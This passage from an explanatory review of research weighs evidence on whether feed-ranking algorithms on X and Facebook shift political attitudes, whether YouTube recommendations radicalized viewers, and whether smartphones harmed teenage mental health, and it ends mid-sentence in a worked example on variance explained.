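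The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the Meta studies found no effect on political attitudes because they tested different feed changes than the challenge did. A chronological feed and a feed with fewer like-minded sources both change the mix of posts but don't target their tone. This explanation is plausible and implies that the content of political posts matters more than which side they come from.

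### Switching X's algorithm on

None of these experiments shows what happens when someone starts using a platform's own algorithm. Researchers could test this on X in 2023 because it let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 4,965 active American users, recruited through a polling company without X's cooperation. Before the study, 76 percent of them used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

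This design tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was 0.12 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference, although the group was large enough to detect a shift of 0.12 SD in the opposite direction.

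Neither switch had any detectable effect on party identity or affective polarization (dislike of the other side), and the combined estimates were close to zero and precise. People did change their minds about what was important and about events in the news.

The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts in each kind of feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 21.5 percent in the chronological feed and 27.3 percent in the algorithmic one. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds.

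The direction of the effect may be specific to X at that time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case was conservative content. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. The same kind of ranking might move people to the left, or not at all, on another platform or in another country.

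### How an effect can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the algorithmic feed on and off to the accounts people follow. Suppose Dana has a chronological feed and follows 50 accounts, none of them run by activists. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which also shows her posts from accounts she doesn't follow, including a popular post about crime by a conservative activist. She likes the post and follows the activist. When she switches back to the chronological feed a month later, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from every account she follows.

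Suppose researchers recruit Dana and thousands of users like her after the algorithm has led them to follow activists. They switch off the algorithm for half of the users and leave it on for the rest, but both groups still see the activists' posts. If those posts changed the users' opinions, the two groups will report similar opinions, and the researchers will report a null result even though the algorithm had influenced everyone in the study.

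Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for several parts of this account. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the study, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off did not change whom they followed.

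The answers people gave at the end of the study also fit. The table shows the averages for the four groups, in percent.

| Feed before and during the study | Chose priorities that Republicans stress | Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Had an unfavorable view of Ukraine's president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
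| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. The answers of people who had left it also stayed close to these. This is what one would expect if the algorithm changes people's attitudes once and the change lasts.

However, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study, so Gauthier and colleagues used the behavior of different people to infer that opinions persist. Some of those people had begun using the algorithm long before the study. Seven weeks may also be too short for opinions to revert after someone stops using the algorithm.

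### Were the chronological users simply different?

Another possible explanation is that people who change a default setting react more strongly to an algorithm than people who leave it alone. Three quarters of the participants had the default feed, and the rest had chosen another. If the two groups differed in this way, switching the algorithm on would have an effect and switching it off would not, even if followed accounts played no part.

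The two groups differed modestly. The chronological users averaged 51.6 years old against 50.1, 63 percent of them had a college education against 56 percent, and they used X somewhat more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain the result. First they reweighted the participants so that each group matched the other's social profile, and the pattern remained. Then they used each person's characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. The algorithm had no larger effect on people who fitted that profile, whichever feed they had actually used, which suggests that such people were not unusually susceptible.

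These checks cover only what the researchers had measured. The researchers acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could lead people both to pick the chronological feed and to respond differently to new content. The similar percentages in the table do not rule this out, because nobody randomly assigned people to their original feeds. But a hidden trait alone would not explain why the algorithm had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed, or why its new users ended up so close to its old ones. Persistence is the better-supported explanation, though it is not proven.

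Better experiments could help distinguish between the two. Researchers could switch chronological users to the algorithm for two months, then move a random half back to the chronological feed and see whether their opinions change back. They could also randomly assign feeds to people opening their first account, who have not yet chosen a setting or followed anyone.

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect evidence, but they cannot show how much the algorithm contributed, because leaving also removes followed accounts and everything else on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In the 2020 Meta project, people who deactivated Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

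Everyone in the Meta chronological-feed experiment had already used Facebook or Instagram, so any lasting effect of the algorithm would have been present in both groups. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on opinions. The gap matters less for affective polarization, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on. The Meta results could also be consistent with a general drift to the right, because the researchers measured mainly how divided people were, and such a drift could leave the distance between the two sides the same.

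The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that feed ranking shifted the political opinions of active American users of X in 2023 who were new to the algorithmic feed. The effect may have been confined to Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to establish that difference reliably.

### What the effects mean for a country

The experiments' results are in different units, but two estimates of the growth of affective polarization in the United States allow an approximate comparison. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the growth at 1.1 SD over 40 years. Stray and colleagues put it at about 0.6 thermometer points a year, or 24 points over the same span. These figures imply that one SD is roughly 22 points.

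| Change to the feed | Length | Change in affective polarization (SD) | Change in opinions on issues (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Meta experiments, 2020 | 3 months | Under 0.03 | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | −0.10 | Not reported |
| More hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | +0.11 | Not reported |
| Five alternative algorithms (Stray and colleagues) | Up to 6 months | −0.03 | Not reported |
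| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None detected | 0.12 to the right |
| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |

The figures for hostile posts are the least certain, because they depend on the conversion and cover only feelings about the other party. The 0.03 for the alternative algorithms comes from an index that also includes how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone, converted in the same way, shrank by about 0.07 SD.

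All of these effects are small for an individual. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. But of the two teams that altered the tone of feeds, Stray and colleagues equate their effect with two and a half years of rising polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues equate theirs with about three. The arithmetic is correct, but national polarization rises so slowly that almost any measurable effect equals a few years of it. The comparison also does not show that feeds caused the rise, which began decades before Facebook existed.

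The effect on a country depends on whether small effects accumulate. If the usual feed kept adding 0.03 SD every three months, it would add 1.2 SD in ten years, more than the entire American increase in 40 years. If it instead shifted people by 0.03 SD once and no further, it would account for less than 3 percent of that increase. Three months of data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough for their participants to settle at a new level, and the effect they measured was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues measured after a week. Both points count against steady accumulation, though the two teams changed feeds in different ways.

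There are also reasons to think the experiments underestimate the effect on society. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most people read social media. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people who felt less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might change what they write to suit the new algorithm. The Integrity Institute concludes that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to American polarization, though it adds that there are other reasons to doubt that it has.

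The size of X's audience limits the algorithm's direct effect on opinions about issues. About 21 percent of American adults say they use X, according to survey figures quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. If the algorithm had shifted all of their opinions by 0.12 SD, the average shift across all American adults would have been about 0.025 SD. Most users already had the algorithmic feed in 2023, so much of that shift would have happened before the experiment began. But journalists and politicians use X heavily, and may pass on what they see there to people who don't use it.

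At least for Facebook in late 2020 and X in 2023, the experiments refute the claim that an engagement-ranked feed raises affective polarization by 0.1 SD or more within a few months, compared with a chronological feed. No one has tested whether such feeds have made a whole country more hostile over ten or fifteen years. Almost everyone in the United States has by now either used them or lives among people who do, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

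## Whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers

The Facebook and X experiments measured changes in everyday political attitudes. Critics of YouTube made a more drastic claim, that its recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists. In March 2018 Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" and was potentially helping to radicalize billions of people. She reasoned that YouTube makes more money the longer people watch, and that its software promotes extreme videos because they hold attention. She did not think anyone at the company intended this.

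Tufekci called the result a rabbit hole, a sequence of recommendations that leads a user who was not looking for extreme videos to increasingly extreme ones. Rabbit holes can radicalize the public only if recommendations grow more extreme as people follow them, many people who were not looking for extreme videos watch them, and watching changes what those people believe.

### What the first reports had to go on

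In Tufekci's test, YouTube followed videos of Donald Trump's rallies with white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. It followed videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders with claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the test unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

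The two reports shared a data source, a program written by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender. The program followed YouTube's recommendations and recorded them. Chaslot's website, AlgoTransparency, lists the Journal's investigation, Tufekci's essay and an article in The Guardian among the reports that used its data. The program did not log in to an account, so it could not show what YouTube recommended to people with a viewing history, or whether anyone clicked.

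Some of this evidence did not concern rabbit holes. Chaslot's program was many times more likely to end up with a pro-Trump video than a pro-Clinton one, whichever candidate it started from. That suggests a political slant, but pro-Trump videos are not necessarily more extreme. Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, searched YouTube for "crisis actor", a conspiracy theorists' term for people who supposedly pretend to be victims of school shootings. He followed the recommendations to a network of about 9,000 conspiracy videos, but someone who searches for that phrase is already looking for the subject.

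The best-known personal story is Caleb Cain's, which Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Cain told PBS that he was depressed and had dropped out of college when his radicalization began. Roose said his biggest breakthrough was a Google researcher's technical talk about the AI behind YouTube's recommendations, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019).

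Cain's story describes what a viewer watched and came to believe, which Chaslot's program could not record. But reporters look for people with experiences like Cain's, so readers cannot tell from their stories how common those experiences are. And no one can know whether Cain would have found similar material elsewhere.

### Commenters who moved toward the far right

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues ran the first large quantitative test. They collected 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels and used them as a record of what people had watched. They sorted the channels into ordinary media and three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were podcasters and academics, such as Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson, who discussed controversial subjects. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them,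 and the "Alt-right" endorsed them.

The researchers looked in 2018 for people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. About 12 percent of those they could track, more than 60,000 people, had by then commented on an Alt-right video. Among people who started with ordinary media channels, the figure was about 5 percent. Roughly 40 percent of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the milder groups.

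This is good evidence that many people moved from milder to more extreme channels, but it does not show why they moved. About two thirds of the 12 percent had commented on only one or two Alt-right videos. The tracking also started with people who had not commented on any, so it could detect only movement toward the Alt-right.

To examine YouTube's part in this, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. The simulated viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and, after following five channel recommendations, came across an Alt-right channel in about one in 25 attempts, compared with about one in 2,000 for video recommendations. These recommendations were not personalized, and the researchers declined to make bold claims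 about the algorithm.

The result also depends on which channels count as extreme. The researchers reserved the Alt-right label for the clearest cases, so they classed Stefan Molyneux as Alt-lite, but *Inside the Cult of Stefan Molyneux* (Jurg, 2023) lists him among prominent white supremacists. A simulated viewer who started from an Intellectual Dark Web channel had a 25 percent chance of finding an Alt-lite channel within five steps but only a 1.5 percent chance of finding an Alt-right one. If channels like Molyneux's belong with the Alt-right, the chance of finding an extremist channel was much higher than 1.5 percent.

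Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev came to nearly the opposite conclusion in late 2019, arguing that YouTube's recommendations favored mainstream channels over radical ones. They also used accounts with no viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) object that tests using such accounts cannot capture what YouTube recommends to real users. This objection applies to both the reassuring result and the worrying one. Ledwich and Zaitsev later repeated their audit with accounts that had a viewing history and found moderate filter bubbles.

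The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips offered an explanation in which the algorithm hardly matters. They argued that an audience for far-right views already existed, and YouTube gave publishers a cheap way to reach it and get paid. Suppose 1,000 people would happily have watched white nationalist videos in 2015, but hardly anyone was making them. These people watch the nearest thing available, Alt-lite videos, and switch when more extreme channels appear in 2017. From their comments alone, researchers could not distinguish them from viewers who had been radicalized, even though their views had not changed.

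### What Americans watched

A 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, which covered what people watched whether or not they commented. Most of the news people watched on YouTube was mainstream and largely centrist, and viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of the news audience. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as a session went on. Between 36 and 41 percent of visits to far-right and "anti-woke" videos came from outside YouTube, for example from a link on another site. The records did not include the recommendations people saw, so the study could not measure how often viewers turned down more extreme videos.

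In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. The researchers used other scholars' lists to label some channels "alternative" (roughly, anti-woke) and others "extremist" (roughly, far right). About 15 percent of participants watched at least one alternative video, and 6 percent watched at least one extremist video.

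Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions in turn. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| Condition | Participants who met it at least once | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 5.4% | 0.07% |
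| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

The participants made about 1.1 million video visits, so the last row amounts to roughly 110 visits in five months. Only 1 percent of participants reached an extremist video in this way.

These conditions are so strict that someone who subscribed to an alternative channel in 2018 because YouTube had recommended it would count as having wanted such videos all along. But dropping both conditions about subscriptions raises the share of participants only from 3.0 to 5.4 percent. The study also missed everything people watched on phones, and Chen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

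Extremist viewing was highly concentrated. About 0.6 percent of participants, or roughly seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Because the estimate is based on so few people, its confidence interval runs up to 4.6 percent. Mainstream news was concentrated too, with 3.8 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of the views, but viewers of alternative and extremist channels were distinguished by their prior attitudes. Participants who had scored high on hostility toward women in a survey two years earlier watched far more of both.

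These records refute the claim that YouTube commonly led ordinary American viewers to extremist videos in 2020. The 2021 study supports the same conclusion for earlier years, but more weakly because it has no data on what YouTube recommended.

### What happens when bots follow every recommendation

Real viewers ignore most of what YouTube suggests. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 fake accounts to see where the suggestions lead. Each account played 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right, and then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for about 20 videos.

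The videos became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 for very left to 1 for very right, the average score of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched went from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail, and the equivalent score on the left went from −0.75 to −0.79. Very-right accounts were, however, getting 37 percent more very-right videos by the end of the trail than at the start, while very-left accounts saw no such growth in very-left videos.

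In the audit, the share of recommendations from channels that researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, before declining. A 2 percent chance repeated 20 times gives a 33 percent chance of at least one such recommendation. In the audit, 36 percent of accounts received one, and even among accounts with centrist histories, 32 percent did. The list included QAnon and white identity channels, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so a recommendation for a Joe Rogan interview could have counted as problematic.

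An audit of this kind lacks a comparison with what the same person would have watched without following the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 Americans from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including 93 who watched a lot of far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one taking the top suggestion beside each video, another a random suggestion from the same list, and the third a random suggestion from the homepage.

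The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. Following the recommendations for longer did not make the videos more partisan. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Within about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost vanished from the sidebar, though they stayed on the homepage longer.

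Some of this moderating effect is to be expected. If people watch little except far-right news, almost any recommender that also suggests popular videos will offer them something milder. Recommendations from earlier years may also have shaped the real viewers' choices, so their histories do not show what people would watch if YouTube had never recommended anything. The 32 centrist viewers matter more for the rabbit-hole claim, and the bots that copied them did not drift to either extreme.

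### Whether watching changes minds

Even if recommendations led people to more partisan videos, the videos might not persuade them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from YouTube. For some participants, two of every four recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed, while for others three agreed and one disagreed. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

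The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

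The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes directly. Liu and colleagues showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage, which for some became steadily more extreme and for others stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates who saw liberal videos did end up with somewhat different opinions from moderates who saw conservative ones, so the survey could detect persuasion.

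These experiments refute the idea that half an hour of slanted recommendations noticeably radicalizes typical viewers on ordinary policy questions. But Tufekci was writing about people who keep returning to YouTube, and about white supremacy and conspiracy theories, topics that Liu and colleagues avoided for ethical reasons. The experiments also could not detect an effect confined to a small group of susceptible people. No one has tested whether months of extremist videos change the beliefs of someone like Cain.

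### The problem of the 2019 change

Defenders of the rabbit-hole claim reply to nearly all of this evidence that YouTube changed its system before researchers could study it properly, which is a serious objection. In 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Chen and colleagues report that YouTube later claimed the time people spent watching such videos because of recommendations had fallen by 50 percent, and by 70 percent for recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. When they published their study, no one had independently checked these claims against viewers' behavior.

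If the 70 percent figure is right, such recommendations produced more than three times as much viewing before the change. The percentage does not show how much viewing that was, or whether it was spread across millions of people or came from a few enthusiasts. Simulated viewers received fewer recommendations of problematic videos as 2019 went on, which suggests the change had some effect.

YouTube also changed which videos were available to recommend. On June 29, 2020, according to Jurg, it removed 25,000 channels, including those of Molyneux and the white supremacists David Duke and Richard Spencer. Chen and colleagues began recording three weeks later. They found few rabbit holes, which could be due as much to the missing channels as to a better recommender.

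Each piece of evidence from before 2019 has a large gap. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013) found that people who opened an extreme-right video were very likely to be offered more of them, but it did not show how they had reached the first one. Chaslot's program recorded recommendations but no viewers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced commenters without recording which recommendations they had followed. *Systematic review*, a literature review of 23 studies from 2013 to 2021, classified only two of them as studies of whether recommendations expose people to increasingly extreme content.

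The 2021 browsing study is the best evidence on the period Tufekci was writing about. The far-right share of YouTube's news audience did not grow between 2016 and 2018, and it should have if YouTube had been radicalizing the public on a large scale. But the share can stay stable while the people in it change. If 300 of every 1,000 far-right viewers lost interest each year and recommendations brought in 300 new ones, the total would stay the same even though YouTube kept drawing people in. These records are very hard to reconcile with the claim that YouTube radicalized billions, but it could still have radicalized some thousands of people.

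Researchers may never learn whether YouTube's old recommender radicalized viewers. They cannot run it again, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that no one outside the company can obtain the full history of its recommendations. Many of the old channels are gone, and the viewers have changed. Chen and colleagues found that the heaviest viewers of extremist videos were already resentful in late 2018, but YouTube might have helped make them so earlier. If YouTube still has detailed records of what it recommended and what people then watched, it could let researchers analyze them.

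### When a warning alters what it warns about

The same difficulty can arise whenever critics persuade a company to act. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2018 YouTube's recommendations led 10 percent of viewers to an extremist channel they had not been looking for, and that the 2019 change cut this to 1 percent. Chen and colleagues would have measured 1 percent in 2020, just as they would have if the figure had always been 1 percent and Tufekci had been wrong. Data collected after a fix may therefore look the same whether the warning was right or wrong, and a more effective fix makes a correct warning look more exaggerated.

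Critics who say that a fix removed the danger need evidence that the danger existed and that the fix reduced it. Otherwise they could excuse any failed prediction, and no later study would count against them. For YouTube, there is some evidence that rabbit-hole recommendations fell, but very little about how many people had been following them. For the period before 2019, the claim of mass radicalization looks wrong, and the claim about a vulnerable minority is untested.

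A warning is easier to judge later if the critic states how many people they expect to be affected and someone measures that number before the company responds. Researchers also get a comparison group if the company introduces a fix for some users before others. Tufekci could not have done much of this herself because, as she complained, Google was reluctant to share data with independent researchers.

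Liu and colleagues partly got around the need for YouTube's old recommender by making their own recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones. The weak effects they found suggest that a somewhat more partisan algorithm would not have had a powerful effect in a single sitting, but don't rule out a slower effect over the years before 2019.

### The audience that YouTube still serves

The evidence from 2020 also supports the narrower criticism that YouTube hosts extremist channels and keeps supplying their existing audience. When participants in Chen and colleagues' study were watching an extremist video, 41 percent of the recommendations beside it were for more extremist videos. When they were watching an alternative video, 48 percent were for more alternative videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of all views of extremist videos.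 YouTube lets the makers of such videos find this audience and earn money from advertising and donations. A Medium article made a similar point in its title, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*.

A small audience can still include dangerous people. New Zealand's Royal Commission concluded that the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had watched Molyneux's channel and donated to it, as Jurg recounts. The finding does not show that the videos caused the attack or that a recommendation led him to them.

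A small percentage of YouTube's users can also be a large number of people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put its active users in the United States at more than 250 million. If 1 percent of them reached an extremist channel through a recommendation they hadn't sought, as in Chen and colleagues' sample, that would be about 2.5 million people in five months. Most would presumably click away, and the sample was too small for a precise estimate. But YouTube has reason to consider the few who keep watching when it decides whether to recommend such videos.

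None of these studies shows what happens on short-video apps. A YouTube viewer usually picks from a list, but TikTok and YouTube Shorts play one video after another, and the viewer chooses only whether to keep watching. Liu and colleagues compare their fourth experiment to Shorts because participants could not choose what came next, but it was a single session about the minimum wage. An audit of a short-video feed would have to vary how long each fake account lingers on a video, since lingering can signal interest even when the viewer never searches, subscribes or clicks.

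## The dispute over smartphones and teenage mental health

Pariser and Tufekci blamed the software that chooses what people see, whereas Twenge mainly blames the time teenagers spend on their phones. In her account, those who spend many hours a day on them see less of their friends and become more depressed, whatever the feed contains. Most of the research therefore measures hours of use and does not record what appeared on the screen.

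The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the fullest case in his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argued that in the early 2010s a childhood of play with friends gave way to one spent on phones. In his view, heavy use deprives teenagers of sleep and company, breaks up their attention and can become addictive. He thinks that girls suffer more, partly because apps such as Instagram encourage them to compare their looks with other people's, and that the damage is greatest during puberty, when the brain is changing quickly.

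### Two questions that need different evidence

Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch restated the argument in a chapter of the World Happiness Report, *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (2026). They separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use substantially raises young people's risk of mental health problems, or regularly exposes them to serious direct harms such as sexual blackmail. They count five hours a day as ordinary because the average American teenager spends nearly that long on social media. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm in many Western countries.

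They answer that social media is not safe and that it was a substantial cause of the rise, though they call the second answer only "highly plausible". They argue that readers should decide the safety question by what is more likely than not, because making children wait until 16 for an account is a small burden compared with leaving millions of them exposed to harm. They acknowledge that they are making the case for the prosecution.

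A product can be unsafe without having caused a historical trend. Alcohol harms teenagers, but it cannot explain why American teenagers became more depressed, because their drinking has fallen to historic lows. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes a talk in which the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers mentions the decline in drinking.

Phones could also have harmed teenagers as a group even if studies of people who quit social media find no benefit. If phones ended the habit of meeting friends after school, they could have made a whole generation lonelier, including teenagers without phones. A girl who quit Instagram today would still have nobody to meet. Haidt called this a cohort effect in a 2023 post in his newsletter, After Babel.

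Haidt and Rausch estimate that social media harms more than ten million American adolescents a year, out of 39 million who use it. They argue that this is enough harm to help explain the decline in teenage mental health. Some of the figures behind the estimate are rough. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to everyone aged 10 to 19 on any platform and get 5.7 million victims, although 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. Even a much lower number would be strong evidence that the apps are unsafe. But they have no comparable count for 2010, and some online bullying may have replaced bullying at school, so the total doesn't show how much harm has increased.

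### What got worse, and where

Teenagers' well-being has declined in many countries, though the size and timing of the decline depend on the measure. In PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Haidt and Rausch cite both results, but the life satisfaction comparison starts three years after the supposed turning point, so it cannot show when the decline began.

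Low life satisfaction is not an illness. Twenge points out a related mismatch in *Social Media Use Is Linked to Mental Health Disorders*, which the National Education Policy Center republished. Studies of change over time have found increases in illness that requires treatment, while studies of individuals mostly use questionnaires about symptoms or happiness. Diagnoses can rise because doctors look harder for illness or the criteria change, and reported distress can rise because teenagers become more willing to admit it.

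*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 120 researchers, who agreed almost unanimously that adolescent mental health had declined in the United States. The researchers were less sure about other countries. At the start of the survey, their most common answer about the Nordic countries was "I don't know", and the final statement on the English-speaking countries noted that trends in suicide differed among them. One critic on the panel cited official American data showing that adolescent wellness had improved and suicide had fallen in the last few years. If such an improvement lasted while teenagers kept their phones, it would count against the simplest version of Haidt's claim.

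In Norwegian school surveys reported in *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health*, anxiety, depressive symptoms and social media use all rose, though depressive symptoms have recently leveled off. Rising together is weak evidence that social media use caused the symptoms, because anything else that grew in those years would fit the same pattern.

Odgers favors other causes. In her talk, she said that the real crisis is among adults, that parents' deaths from overdoses more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and that caregivers' mental health is among the strongest predictors of how children fare. Her explanation fits the American timing, but American overdoses cannot explain why life satisfaction fell in 40 places at once, though the causes may differ between countries.

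### How researchers arrived at 0.4 percent

The best-known evidence against Twenge came from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford, who used three large surveys from Britain and the United States covering more than 300,000 teenagers and parents. Their institute announced the findings under the headline *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2019).

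Anyone who analyzes such a survey has to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and which other facts about the teenager to hold constant. Suppose a survey has ten questions about well-being and five about technology use, and a researcher may average any combination of questions on each subject. That allows 1,023 measures of well-being and 31 of technology use. If the researcher can also choose whether to adjust for family background, there are 63,426 possible analyses.

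Orben and Przybylski counted more than 600 million possible ways to analyze the survey data and ran a large sample of them, a method called specification curve analysis. Depending on the analysis, technology use was associated with better well-being, worse well-being or no difference. It explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. The association for being bullied was 4.3 times as strong as for technology use.

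This method prevents researchers from reporting only the analysis that suits them, but it also gives weight to analyses that have little to do with the claim. According to Haidt and Rausch, the well-being measures included whether a child was restless, shared treats with other children and was generally obedient. Twenge made two further objections in *Increases in Depression, Self-Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020). Several studies that found small associations had included television, which has a weaker link with well-being and which teenagers have watched less since 2010. Some had also adjusted for factors such as physical activity, which may be part of how the harm happens. If a phone makes a girl depressed by keeping her awake, comparing her only with girls who sleep equally badly hides the harm.

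In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalyzed the same surveys, looking separately at social media, at girls and at symptoms of depression and anxiety. The typical association was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, on a scale similar to a correlation. For girls that corresponds to roughly 4 percent of the variation, ten times the original figure. The second analysis is the better test of the claim, because the claim is about girls, social media and depression. Narrowing an analysis after seeing the data can produce a strong result by luck, but these restrictions follow from the claim itself.

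Combining different outcomes can hide differences between them, just as combining boys and girls can. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but about 0.13 for depression alone. Hancock had already told Scientific American, for *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*, that using social media is "essentially a trade-off", with small advantages and small drawbacks. An average near zero describes that mixture correctly, but it is a poor guide to the experience of a girl who gets only the drawbacks.

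### How 0.4 percent can mean double the risk

A hypothetical group of 1,000 girls shows why the share of variance explained can mislead. Forty use social media for more than five hours a day, and eight of those 40, or 20 percent, are depressed. Among the other 960, 96 are depressed, or 10 percent, so heavy users have twice the risk.

The share of variance explained depends on the proportion of heavy users *h*, the difference in risk *d*, and the proportion of all the girls who are depressed *p*:

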